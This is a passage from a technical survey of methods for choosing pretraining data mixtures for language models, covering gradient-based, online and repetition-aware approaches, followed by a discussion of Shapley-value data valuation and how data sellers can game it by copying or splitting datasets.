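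Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients are (1, 2) for web pages, (2, 1) for forums and (2, −2) for code. They sum to (5, 1), so the scores are 7, 11 and 8. Forums score highest because their gradient agrees with that of web pages. Code's gradient has zero inner product with the sum of the other two, so its whole score comes from the size of its own gradient, yet it still scores higher than web pages. DoGE therefore favours domains that help the model learn others, as well as domains where it still has a lot to learn.

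Fan and colleagues trained DoGE's proxy model, which has 82 million parameters, on the seven domains of SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama. They then used the averaged domain weights to train a model with 684 million parameters. Its average perplexity was 15.8, compared with 16.5 for equal shares. DoReMi's mixture gave 17.2 when its two small models trained for as many steps as DoGE's proxy, and 16.1 when they trained for five times as many.

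DoGE can also choose weights for a target domain that is missing from the training data. To do this, it compares each training domain's gradient with the target domain's gradient instead of with the sum of the training domains' gradients. When the target was Catalan, DoGE raised the weights of French and Spanish, and when the target was Dutch, it raised the weight of German.

### Changing the mixture in the final run

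*Efficient Online Data Mixing For Language Model Pre-Training* (Albalak, Pan and colleagues, 2023) avoids proxies. It treats the choice of domain as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must choose between playing the slot machine that has paid best and trying the others. Each domain is a machine, and its payout is the current training loss on that domain. Training computes this loss anyway, so the method adds almost no computation. On the Pile, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens this way reached a perplexity 4.8% lower than with the Pile's own proportions and 2.4% lower than with DoReMi's. Its accuracy on MMLU, a four-option exam, was 28.4%, against 27.5% with the Pile's proportions, but guessing gives 25%, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

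Rewarding high loss brings back the ambiguity that DoReMi's reference model was meant to remove. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Data Optimization*, reply with a method, ADO, that estimates the unavoidable part of the loss during the run. For each domain they fit a curve to the loss so far,

Lᵢ(n) = eᵢ + bᵢ · n^(−aᵢ)

where n is the number of training examples seen and eᵢ is the level below which the loss won't fall. The slope of the curve gives the expected improvement per example, aᵢ(Lᵢ − eᵢ)/n. ADO multiplies this by the domain's natural share and by the square root of its recent share in training. The last factor is there because a domain that the model has hardly seen can't have caused its own improvement.

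Suppose that code has a loss of 1.2, a floor of 1.0 and an exponent of 0.3, while web text has a loss of 3.0, a floor of 2.6 and an exponent of 0.1. Then a(L − e) is 0.06 for code and 0.04 for web text, so ADO gives more weight to code, other things being equal. The bandit method would give more weight to web text because its loss is higher. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison using 124-million-parameter models, the bandit method did end with a higher loss on GitHub code than ADO (1.54 against 1.40).

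### Whether the updates track the real effect of a mixture

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, show that DoReMi, DoGE and an older online method called Skill-It can all be written as solutions to the same problem. Each implicitly assumes that the next stretch of training will change the loss on domain i by a weighted sum of the mixture's shares:

next Lᵢ = Lᵢ − (Aᵢ₁w₁ + … + Aᵢₖwₖ)

Aᵢⱼ is the amount by which training on domain j lowers the loss on domain i. To reduce the total loss, the update multiplies domain j's weight, wⱼ, by the exponential of the step size times the sum of column j. The methods differ in how they set the entries of A. DoReMi uses excess losses on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which amounts to assuming that no domain helps another. DoGE uses inner products of gradients, and Skill-It trains a separate model on each domain to measure how the losses on the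 other domains change.

Chen and colleagues tested these assumptions by training models with 160 million parameters up to a certain point, continuing them on many different mixtures, and fitting A to the resulting losses. The linear form explained about 95% of the variation, so it is a good assumption. However, the methods' own values for A were often far from the fitted ones. Methods with less accurate values tended to produce worse models, although accuracy accounted for only about half of the variation in results.

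The Aioli method therefore measures A during the run. At the start of each round, it trains for short, interleaved intervals on mixtures dominated by one domain at a time, records how every validation loss changes, and solves for A. It then updates the mixture and trains on it for the rest of the round. This needs no extra training runs, but it requires repeated evaluations on validation data.

The comparison used six sets of SlimPajama domains, each with two to seven domains. Each difference is a method's average test perplexity minus that of equal shares, so negative numbers are improvements. The data mixing law is the exponential formula of Ye and colleagues.

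| Method | Extra full-length runs | Sets where it beat equal shares | Best difference | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 |
| Skill-It | 1 per domain | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 |
| Data mixing law | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

Skill-It improved more than Aioli on three of the six sets, so Aioli's advantage is its consistency. The test is somewhat unfair to DoReMi, which doesn't try to minimise average loss. The runs were also very short: based on the stated batch size and number of steps, they used about 80 million tokens for the small sets and 650 million for the full one, compared with about 100 billion in the original DoReMi experiments. The results are good evidence that these update rules can go badly wrong, but weak evidence about how often they do so in a long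 run.

### Comparisons with simple mixtures

The early papers mostly compared their methods with the Pile's hand-picked proportions or with equal shares. Jiang and colleagues also tested the natural distribution, which they say very few earlier studies had done, and it came second only to ADO. For models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on about 125 billion tokens, average accuracy on seven tasks was 59.0% for ADO, 58.5% for the natural distribution, 57.5% for DoReMi and 55.7% for equal shares. On the Pile's validation data, the natural distribution slightly beat ADO. At least some of DoReMi's original gain may therefore have come from comparing it with a weak baseline.

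Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*. They reimplemented nine baselines, including three versions of DoReMi and two of the bandit method, and trained models with 550 million to 4.1 billion parameters on Dolma. They measured how well the models predicted correct answers in coding, mathematics, translation, reasoning and general knowledge. UniMax was the best baseline both when data was plentiful and when the researchers simulated a shortage. It sets the domains' shares without any training, making them as equal as possible while capping how often any domain repeats.

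This result conflicts with the usual view of the field. In their 2026 survey, Chen, Miao and colleagues write that mixtures learned with auxiliary models can outperform simple rules, but that evaluation isn't standardised. Held and colleagues compared methods in a common set-up, which makes their results more informative than those of papers that each tested a new method against its own choice of baselines. But they used only one corpus, and models far smaller than those now in use.

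Held and colleagues improved on UniMax by adding information about downstream tasks. They trained one small model on each of 17 datasets, scored all of them on the tasks, and shifted the UniMax mixture toward the datasets that helped. DoReMi and the bandit method don't use such scores. Jiang and colleagues defend leaving them out of ADO because a mixture tuned to a few benchmarks may overfit them. But they acknowledge that ADO can't account for the possibility that code might help with reasoning unless developers give code a larger starting share.

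### Savings, noise and reproduction

Training fewer models doesn't always take less compute. DoReMi's two small models used 8% of the compute of the 8-billion-parameter run, about the same share as the Olmix swarm used relative to its target. DoReMi's share stays the same in longer runs because it trains its small models for as many steps as the target, while the swarm's share shrinks. Xie and colleagues suggest stopping early, since most of the change in the domain weights happens near the start, but they leave this to future work. Online methods add much less compute; ADO, for example, added about 20 minutes to a run of three and a half days.

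Online methods could also outperform any fixed mixture if a model needs different data at different stages of training. Jiang and colleagues show in toy problems that some orderings of the data are far better than a random one, but finding them took much more computation than training. With language models, however, Fan and colleagues found no clear improvement in average perplexity when they divided DoGE's weights into two or three successive stages instead of averaging them over the whole run. Using ten stages made perplexity much worse. ADO changes its mixture slowly by design, giving 90% of the weight at each step to a running average of past preferences and 10% to the current one.

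DoReMi averages its weights to reduce noise, but some remains. Fan and colleagues found that the weights oscillated strongly from step to step. Even the averaged weights differed by 0.08 per domain between the shorter and longer runs, when the mean weight across the seven domains was only 0.14. DoGE's weights were steadier, differing by less than 0.015 when the researchers changed the size of the proxy.

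A mixture chosen with one tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can work poorly with another. When Albalak and colleagues tried DoReMi's published proportions for the Pile, perplexity was 0.7% worse than with the Pile's own proportions. DoReMi's proxy model had used a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, while theirs used 50,000. Proportions recomputed for the smaller vocabulary gave perplexity 2.6% better than with the Pile's own. Nobody has explained why vocabulary size would matter so much.

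The bandit method had a different problem, a mismatch between its published formula and its released code. The formula multiplies the estimated rewards by an exploration rate that shrinks toward zero during training. Held and colleagues noticed that this pushes the mixture toward equal shares whatever the losses are. The code leaves the factor out. The bandit paper's first author confirmed to them that the reported experiments used that code, so a team working from the paper alone would have tested a different method.

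## Scarce data, repetition and misleading small experiments

Most of the methods described so far choose a domain's share without considering how much text the domain contains. A small domain can fill a large share only through repetition. If a run uses R tokens in total, and a domain of N tokens gets the share p, its repetition count is

pR/N

Chen and colleagues give the example of code that makes up 5% of a corpus but 40% of the training mixture. A run with as many tokens as the corpus goes through the code eight times. Whether eight is too many depends on how much a model still learns from text it has already seen.

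### What repetition costs

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure this. Their largest, with 8.7 billion parameters, ended with a loss only 0.5% higher after four passes through 44 billion tokens than after one pass through 178 billion. This is the origin of the common rule that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text. In the formula they fitted, r passes through N tokens are worth as much as

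N · (1 + 15(1 − e^(−(r−1)/15)))

fresh tokens. Four passes count as 3.7, 16 as 10.5 and 40 as 14.9, and no number of passes counts as more than 16. The formula therefore allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge that it underestimates the final loss of models that overfit, such as those trained for 44 passes. They also always repeated the entire dataset, while a mixture usually repeats some domains and not others.

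Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that the tolerable number of passes varies a lot. They value repeated text by finding how much fresh text would have produced the same loss. If four passes through 1 billion tokens do as well as one pass through 2.5 billion, the 3 billion repeated tokens have replaced 1.5 billion fresh ones, so each is worth half a fresh token. The number of passes at which this happens is the *critical epoch count*, and in their experiments it was roughly

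2.7 · (training tokens per parameter)^0.24

The measured values were four or five for runs of up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for runs of 300 tokens per parameter. Model size hardly mattered as long as the number of tokens grew with it. But when every model had the same 1 billion unique tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, while one with 2 billion reached it after about four.

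Repeating training text can do harm. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass through the same text ended with a higher loss. When only part of the training text was repeated, the harm was about a quarter of what their whole-corpus formula implied. The harm also depended on the kind of text. When they trained a separate 59-million-parameter model on each source, the loss on code after 16 passes was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books hadn't risen. A single limit on repetition for all domains is therefore likely to be too loose for code or too strict for prose. The timing of the passes mattered even more, since training on each chunk of text several times in a row raised loss by up to 0.46 compared with spacing the passes out.

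The experiments used small models trained without weight decay, a standard technique that keeps parameters close to zero and reduces the harm from repeating data. The exact limits could easily differ in a production run.

### Capping the repetition count

A developer who wants at most k passes through a domain needs pR/N ≤ k, which means

p ≤ kN/R

In the earlier example with code and web text, the best share of code was 0.62. If the available code amounts to 10% of the tokens in the run, that share requires 6.2 passes through the code. A cap of k = 4 passes limits the share to 0.40, and the predicted average score worsens from about 1.216 to 1.234. The penalty for leaving the natural distribution only brought the share down to 0.48, which is still above the limit. The cap probably worsens the score by less than the predicted 0.018, because the law behind these numbers counts six passes through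 the code as six times as much fresh code.

Developers can apply the cap to the swarm's random mixtures, to the solver that picks the final mixture, or to both. Chen and colleagues tried all three with k = 4. With the cap only on the swarm, the solver still picked a mixture that went through one domain five times, and the target model averaged 0.775 BPB. With the cap only on the solver, the mixture stayed within the limit and the average improved to 0.765. Capping both gave 0.786, the worst of the three. They suggest this is probably because a capped swarm covers less of the space of mixtures, so the regression has less to learn from. They therefore advise developers to cap only the solver.

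The value of k changes the result considerably. As k rose from 2 to infinity, the share of web pages on software development kept growing, while the share of literature shrank. Under tight caps, literature evidently got part of its share because more useful text was scarce.

### Repetition mismatch

A cap also reduces a problem with the proxies. The Olmix proxies trained on 3 billion tokens and the targets on 100 billion. If both draw from the same pool and give a domain the same share of the mixture, the target run makes about 33 times as many passes through that domain. A proxy may complete less than one pass, so its score doesn't measure the effect of a tenth.

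Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, isolated this effect by mixing a large web crawl with WikiText, which contains 117 million tokens from highly rated Wikipedia articles. For each of five run lengths, they searched in steps of 5 percentage points for the share of WikiText that gave the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. The table shows their results for a model with 1.17 billion parameters; the passes are calculated from the first two columns.

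| Tokens in the run | Best share, full WikiText | Passes through WikiText | Best share, WikiText shrunk with the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 million | 100% | 2.0 | 5% |
| 468 million | 70% | 2.8 | 5% |
| 935 million | 30% | 2.4 | 15% |
| 1.87 billion | 30% | 4.8 | 15% |
| 3.74 billion (target) | 15% | 4.8 | 15% |

In the shortest run, the best choice was to train only on WikiText, which meant just two passes over it. A developer who copied that mixture to the target run would make 32 passes and set WikiText's share 0.85 too high.

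The last column shows the remedy, which the developers of the MiniMax-01 language model had used earlier. If the short run has 1/S of the target's tokens, the developers also keep only 1/S of the documents in each source. The repetition count is then

p · (R/S) / (N/S) = pR/N

so every share leads to the same number of passes in the short run as in the long one. With this control, the shortest run picked 5% WikiText and missed the best share by 0.10. With PubMed, a collection of biomedical abstracts, in place of WikiText, the error for the same model was 0.15 with control and 0.70 without.

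An error of 0.10 is still large when the best share is 0.15, because the model would see only a third as much WikiText as it should. The four-pass rule needs no experiments and gives a share of 4 × 117 million / 3.74 billion, or 0.125, which is closer to the best share than the controlled experiment's result. The rule also comes closer than the shortest controlled run for all three models with at least 345 million parameters, on both WikiText and PubMed, though often by less than one step of the search. Zhou and colleagues clearly show that ignoring repetition ruins small experiments, but they don't show that one controlled experiment is better than a rule of thumb.

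#### Where the remedy does worse

For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, control made the prediction worse. The error was 0.55 with control and 0.25 without it on WikiText, and 0.50 with control and 0.30 without it on PubMed. This model did best with about 24 passes through WikiText in the target run. Zhou and colleagues explain that a model that needs so many passes can't learn enough from a sixteenth of the unique text.

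The shortest controlled run recommended too little scarce text for all five model sizes and both datasets. Chai and Xiong's results suggest that this is because repetition looks more harmful in the short run than it will be in the long one. Cutting the run to a sixteenth without shrinking the model also cuts the tokens per parameter to a sixteenth, which roughly halves the critical epoch count by their formula. They also found that the best number of passes hardly changed when unique text grew in proportion to model size, so shrinking the proxy model along with its data might avoid the bias. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this because they kept the model size fixed.

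Longer experiments also reduce the need for control. Without it, developers can find the best share at several run lengths and extrapolate the best number of passes linearly. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model on WikiText, extrapolating from the two shortest lengths gave an error of 0.09, and using the four shortest gave 0.01. The controlled predictions were worse at three and four lengths, with errors of 0.22 and 0.11. A single controlled run uses 6% of the target's tokens, while the two shortest uncontrolled runs together use 19%, so the controlled run achieves about the same accuracy with roughly a third of the tokens. But these percentages are for each mixture tried, and the proxies are as large as the target, so a search over ten mixtures at the shortest length would use about 60% of the target's compute.

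#### Three sources

Zhou and colleagues then combined the web crawl with both WikiText and PubMed. A single controlled run length was no longer enough:

| Model | Mixture | Web / WikiText / PubMed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 757 million | Predicted from one length | 85 / 7.5 / 7.5% | 2.852 |
| 757 million | Best two-source shares combined | 65 / 15 / 20% | 2.775 |
| 757 million | Predicted from two lengths (also the best found) | 65 / 17.5 / 17.5% | 2.770 |
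| 124 million | Predicted from one length | 75 / 12.5 / 12.5% | 3.013 |
| 124 million | Best two-source shares combined | 30 / 35 / 35% | 2.943 |
| 124 million | Predicted from two lengths | 57 / 21.5 / 21.5% | 2.930 |
| 124 million | Predicted from four lengths | 51 / 24.5 / 24.5% | 2.920 |
| 124 million | Best found | 45 / 25 / 30% | 2.918 |

For the larger model, short runs at two lengths identified the best mixture. But its loss was only 0.005 lower than that of the mixture made by combining the shares from the two-source experiments, and rerunning some of those experiments with other random seeds changed the loss by up to 0.0085. Finding those shares, however, took full-length searches on each scarce source, which the short runs avoid. All these losses were measured on held-out WikiText and PubMed, so they don't show which mixture is best for web text or exam questions.

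### A mixing law with repetition built in

Instead of matching the repetition count in every experiment, developers can make it part of the formula. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, did this at Apple with more than 2,000 training runs. Each combined plentiful generic text with a limited *target domain*, such as German, French, Swahili or mathematical web pages. Their law first counts the effective tokens in the run. With r for the repetition count of the target domain, it is

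D = (1 − p)R + τN · (1 + r₁(1 − e^(−(r−1)/r₁)))

The first term is the generic text, which never repeats and so counts in full. The second has the same form as Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, but with a fitted constant r₁ in place of 15 and a factor τ for how much a target token is worth relative to a generic one. The predicted loss on the target domain is

L = E + A/D^α + γp

E is the loss that remains however much data the model gets, and γ adds a penalty for a high target share. At first, raising p adds valuable target tokens. Once the second term has levelled off, further increases only replace fresh generic text with repeats that add almost nothing, and the loss rises. A second version of the law adds a term for model size, and in this version a shortage of data raises the loss more for larger models.

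#### How much repetition a mixture tolerates

The best repetition count rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million tokens of German, for example, the best share of German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million, which trained on about five times as many tokens. Both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German data. In runs with two scarce domains, the best count for the smallest datasets was around 30.

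Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the four-pass rule and attribute the difference to the constant supply of fresh generic text, which keeps the model from overfitting. The contrast is partly misleading because the two figures measure different things. Repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text for up to four passes, while fifteen to twenty passes give the lowest loss on German when no more German text is available. Muennighoff and colleagues themselves found useful gains up to about 16 passes without any mixing.

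Training length relative to model size explains more of the difference. Sedova and colleagues trained most of their models on about 100 tokens per parameter. Zhou and colleagues' largest model had about 3 tokens per parameter and did best with five passes, while their smallest had 125 and did best with 24. Both sets of results are consistent with Chai and Xiong's finding that models tolerate more repetition when trained on more tokens per parameter. Mixing in other data probably helps too, since Chai and Xiong found much less harm when only part of the data was repeated. A cap of four passes is therefore probably too strict for small models in long runs if the aim is to do well on the scarce domain.

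That aim doesn't account for the other data that repetition displaces. Among Sedova and colleagues' 101-million-parameter models, the best at predicting German averaged 39.7% on English benchmarks when 1 billion German tokens were available. When only 50 million were available, the best model at predicting German had a lower German share as a result, and averaged 43.7% on the English benchmarks.

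#### How well the law extrapolates

To test the law on longer runs, Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of training and used it to predict the loss in the second half. They measured accuracy with a weighted R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average loss. The law scored 0.95 for German and 0.88 for mathematics, while a law that ignores repetition scored 0.78 for both. When the target domain was the best-rated part of a web crawl, their law scored 0.71 and the one that ignores repetition scored 0.14.

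Predicting the loss for a larger model was harder. They fitted the version of the law that includes model size to all but the largest model, and its R² on the largest model was 0.65 for German, 0.73 for mathematics, 0.69 for Swahili and 0.93 for French. The law that ignores repetition did almost as well on German and mathematics, with 0.59 and 0.71.

The share that the law recommends matters more to a developer than the loss it predicts. Sedova and colleagues measured how many training tokens each recommendation wasted compared with using the best share. In the test on longer runs, the median waste was 26% for their law and 88% for the one that ignores repetition. On the largest models, their law wasted 24% for mathematics, 58% for German and at least 94% for French and Swahili. The French and Swahili figure is partly an artefact, because they counted any recommendation outside the range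 of tested shares as 100% waste. The French result still shows that a law can predict losses accurately and fail to identify a good mixture. None of these tests included models with more than a billion parameters.

The repetition count may not need to be exactly optimal. In the experiments with two scarce domains, a wide range of counts did at least as well as the best count would have done with 10% less compute. Sedova and colleagues also took the best count for each domain from the two-domain law, 35 for Wikipedia and 17 for scientific papers, and used both in one run. That run beat the best mixture from a search that kept the two domains' shares in proportion to their sizes.

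### Widening the domain instead

Developers often decide how small a domain is. A strict quality filter leaves little text, which training must repeat, while a looser one supplies more text of lower average quality. Sedova and colleagues compared bands of web pages ranked by a quality classifier. They used 101-million-parameter models and chose the best share for each band. After 30 billion training tokens, the top 1% of pages gave a loss of 2.80, compared with 2.33 for pages between the 90th and 99th percentiles. In runs of up to about 5 billion tokens, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles did best.

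When the researchers cut the quality groups to the same size, the stricter filter always did better, so the looser filter's advantage had come from having more text. With ten times as much text in every band, pages between the 95th and 99th percentiles stayed ahead for all 30 billion tokens. The right quality threshold therefore depends on how long the run is, and a filter that looks best in a short experiment can be too strict for the final model.

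## The Shapley value of a training example

A quality filter like the one behind Olmo 3 scores each page on its own, so two copies of a good page both get a high score. The leave-one-out value makes the opposite error and gives both copies zero. The Shapley value divides the credit between them. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, and two groups proposed it for training data in 2019. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), who wrote *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, were building a data market with one of the largest hospitals in the US. Analysts would pay to train models on patients' records, and the researchers needed a rule for dividing the money among the patients. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, named the quantity *Data Shapley* and tested it mainly as a measure of data quality.

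For n training examples and a utility function U, the Shapley value of example i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ U(S ∪ {i}) − U(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other examples, |S| is the number of examples in S, and n! = 1 · 2 · … · n is the number of orders in which n examples can be arranged. We get the same value by averaging i's marginal contribution over all subsets of each size from 0 to n − 1, then averaging those n averages. Every subset size therefore counts equally, although there are far more subsets of medium size than very small or nearly complete ones.

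Jia and colleagues give a more intuitive interpretation. Suppose developers add the examples one at a time in random order, retrain the model after each addition, and credit each example with the resulting change in utility. An example's Shapley value is its average credit over all n! orders. The two definitions agree because an example is equally likely to be in any position and, for a given position, every set of other examples that could fill the earlier positions is equally likely.

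### Three examples, two of them identical

Suppose A and B are identical and C is different. Accuracy is 0.50 without training data, 0.70 with A or B or both, 0.65 with C alone, and 0.80 with C and at least one of A and B. The leave-one-out values are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.10 for C. The table gives the credits for all six orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
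|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| C, A, B | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.0917 | 0.0917 | 0.1167 |

The three values add up to 0.30, which is exactly how much the data raised accuracy. The leave-one-out values add up to only 0.10.

### What the axioms mean for data

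Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies the following four conditions, or *axioms*:

- *Null player*: an example that changes no subset's utility gets zero. B doesn't fall under this axiom. Removing it from the full set changes nothing, but adding it to the empty set raises accuracy by 0.20.
- *Symmetry*: two examples that add the same amount to every subset get the same value. A and B do, so the person who collected an example earns no more from it than someone who copied it.
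- *Linearity*: if the utility is a sum of several scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score. Test accuracy is an average over test examples, so developers can break a value down by test example. A market can also calculate payments separately for each application that uses the data.
- *Efficiency*: the values add up to U(N) − U(∅), the utility of the full set minus that of the empty one. If utility is money, the market pays out the whole gain and no more.

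Ghorbani and Zou list every condition except efficiency and claim that these determine the Shapley value up to a constant factor. They also reject leave-one-out for failing their conditions. Both claims are mistaken, because the leave-one-out value satisfies null player, symmetry and linearity, as does the Banzhaf value, which the next section covers. Among rules that take a weighted average of marginal contributions, only efficiency singles out the Shapley value. Efficiency is a good reason to use the Shapley value for dividing a fixed sum of money, but a poor one for cleaning a dataset, where only the ranking matters.

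Another limitation is that the axioms take the utility function as given. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that training a model on the full dataset leaves much of that function undefined. For example, ordinary linear regression on 100 variables has no unique solution with only 80 records. An analyst could defensibly switch to a different kind of regression for small subsets or treat them as worthless. The code for the OpenDataVal benchmark ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default.

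Such choices change the values without changing the final model. In the three-example game, suppose the developers decide that one example is too little to train on, and give each single-example set the untrained model's score of 0.50. C's value then rises from 0.117 to 0.133, while A's and B's drop from 0.092 to 0.083. Diehl and Wilson show that someone who wants to favour certain contributors can, with little effort, search the defensible utility functions for the one that favours those contributors most. The fairness of the Shapley value therefore depends on the choice of utility function, which the axioms don't constrain.

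### Copying an example

Suppose the training set at first contains only A and C, which belong to different owners. A adds 0.20 if it comes before C and 0.15 if it comes after, so its value is 0.175, and C's is 0.125. Now A's owner submits B, a copy of A, under another name. The owner's total rises to 0.183 and C's value drops to 0.117, although the model is no better.

Copying pays because the data is worth more when it arrives early. With one copy, the owner's data arrives before C in half of the orders. With two copies, at least one of them arrives before C in two thirds of the orders. With m copies the owner's total is

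0.20 · m/(m + 1) + 0.15 · 1/(m + 1)

This is 0.195 for ten copies, and as the number of copies grows it approaches 0.20, the amount the data would add if nobody else had contributed any. C's value falls toward 0.10, its leave-one-out value.

*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this holds whenever returns diminish, meaning that an example never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. In the paper's example, one of three players adds 3 on its own, an average of 2 when joining one other player, and 1 when joining both. Its Shapley value is the average of these contributions, 2. After the player is copied once, the weights on the contributions become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the combined value of the player and its copy is 7/3. Under the Banzhaf value, a single copy leaves the combined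 value unchanged. The proof assumes that a copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original. This is only roughly true in practice, since training on an example twice usually changes the model a little.

People designing data markets had noticed the problem before Data Shapley appeared. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) describes two sellers who offer identical data and each receive half of the payment. If one seller also offers a copy of the data, that seller receives two thirds. The paper concludes that the Shapley conditions aren't enough for goods that anyone can copy for free, and adds robustness to replication as a requirement.

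*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) demonstrates the effect with handwritten digits. One party had images of 0 and 8, the other had images of 2 and 8, and the task was to tell all three digits apart. The second party submitted up to four replicas of its dataset. With accuracy as the utility function, the second party's combined Shapley value rose with each replica, while the first party's value fell. With the paper's utility function, which is designed to resist copying, the two parties' totals stayed equal.

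### Splitting a dataset

An owner can also gain without copying data, by registering parts of a dataset under different names. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this a *shell company attack* in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. The attack works against markets that save computation by treating each owner's whole dataset as one player.

Suppose two owners each have two similar examples, and the first example used in training raises accuracy by 20 points, the second by 10, the third by 5 and the fourth by 2.5. The Shapley value gives each owner 18.75 points. If one owner registers its two examples as separate sellers, its total rises to 20 and the other owner's falls to 17.5. Lee and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from a single source, splitting raises the owner's expected total whenever the gains shrink more and more slowly as data accumulates, as they usually do.

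Their remedy is to calculate a Shapley value for each example and give each owner the sum of the values of their examples. In the example above, each owner then gets 18.75 points however they register their data. Lee and colleagues prove that no other rule satisfies their versions of the four axioms together with the requirement that a group's value not depend on how the others divide their data. But this remedy doesn't help against copying, because copying adds new examples to the game. The three-example game already used a separate value for each example, and the owner who copied still gained.

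Splitting can pay even more when data is complementary, meaning that the pieces are worth more together than separately. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider two owners whose datasets are worthless separately and worth 1 together, as might happen with the two halves of a set of translations. Each owner gets 1/2. If one owner splits their data between two accounts and the model needs both parts, each of the three accounts gets 1/3, so the splitter gets 2/3. With k accounts, all of them needed, the splitter gets k/(k + 1). Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment rule can both give every registered seller the exact Shapley value and remove the incentive to register under several names. Each extra account gains less than the one before, so a small fee per account would limit the splitting.

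Burnat and Davidson propose grouping copies and near-copies into clusters and calculating values for the clusters instead of the accounts. On artificial classification tasks, sellers who submitted copies through several accounts earned 1.74 times what they would have earned honestly under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times under the clustered version. The method works only if the copies are recognised. A similarity test would not detect a seller who divides a dataset into parts with no overlap, so the market would need other evidence, such as identity checks.

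### The first experiments

Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on small models, which they could retrain many times. They estimated the values by sampling random orders in which to add the training examples (explained in the section on costs). Language models need a different approach, such as In-Run Data Shapley (covered in the section on gradients).

To test how well Shapley values identify wrong labels, they flipped the labels of 600 out of 3,000 emails in a spam collection, and mislabelled 100 out of 1,000 photographs of flowers and 100 out of 1,000 pictures of clothing. They then inspected the examples from lowest Shapley value to highest. On all three datasets, they found the wrong labels with fewer inspections this way than by using leave-one-out values or a random order. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers, but hardly better than chance for the emails and the clothing.

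To plot removal curves, the researchers trained models on UK Biobank health records to predict breast cancer and skin cancer. Each training set had 500 patients who later received the diagnosis and 500 who didn't. The researchers removed patients one at a time and retrained the model after each removal. Accuracy fell quickly when they removed the most valuable patients first, and rose initially when they removed the least valuable first. They also trained a second model to predict patients' values from their data, and used it to choose which of 2,000 new patients to add. Adding the patients with the highest predicted values improved accuracy more than adding random ones, while adding those with the lowest could reduce it.

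Shapley values also helped adapt models to a different kind of data when the values were calculated on test data of that kind. Ghorbani and Zou trained a classifier on 1,155 images of skin lesions from a web search and tested it on images that specialists had made and labelled. Removing the training images with negative values and weighting the others in proportion to their values raised accuracy from 29.6% to 37.8%. They did the same for a classifier that identifies gender from faces. Only 21% of the training images showed women, while the test set was balanced by sex and skin colour. All images with negative values showed men, the most valuable 20% showed women, and accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5%. These values measure how well an example suits a particular test set, so an image with a negative value may be good training data for another purpose.

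Ghorbani and Zou write that they don't propose paying people exactly according to the Shapley values of their data, and that their framework leaves out aspects of personal data such as privacy.

### Whether high values pick a good training set

Choosing the m examples with the highest Shapley values can give a worse training set than another choice of m examples, even though the values divide credit fairly. Suppose that an untrained model gets 50% of the test cases right. A and B are again identical, and training on either or both gets another 20% right. Training on C gets a different 5% right. The Shapley values are 0.10 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.05 for C. The two highest-valued examples, A and B, give an accuracy of 70%, while A and C would give 75%.

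Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* that for any list of Shapley values and any two different subsets, there are two utility functions that both produce this list but rank the subsets differently. Calculating the values reduces the utilities of 2ⁿ subsets to n numbers, which can discard information needed to compare the two subsets.

Their example has three clients and a test set with equal amounts of three types of data. In one case, each client has a different type, so any two clients together reach a utility of 2/3. In the other, clients 1 and 2 have the same two types and client 3 has the third. Clients 1 and 2 together still reach 2/3, but clients 1 and 3 reach 1. Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the values whether replacing client 2 with client 3 would help.

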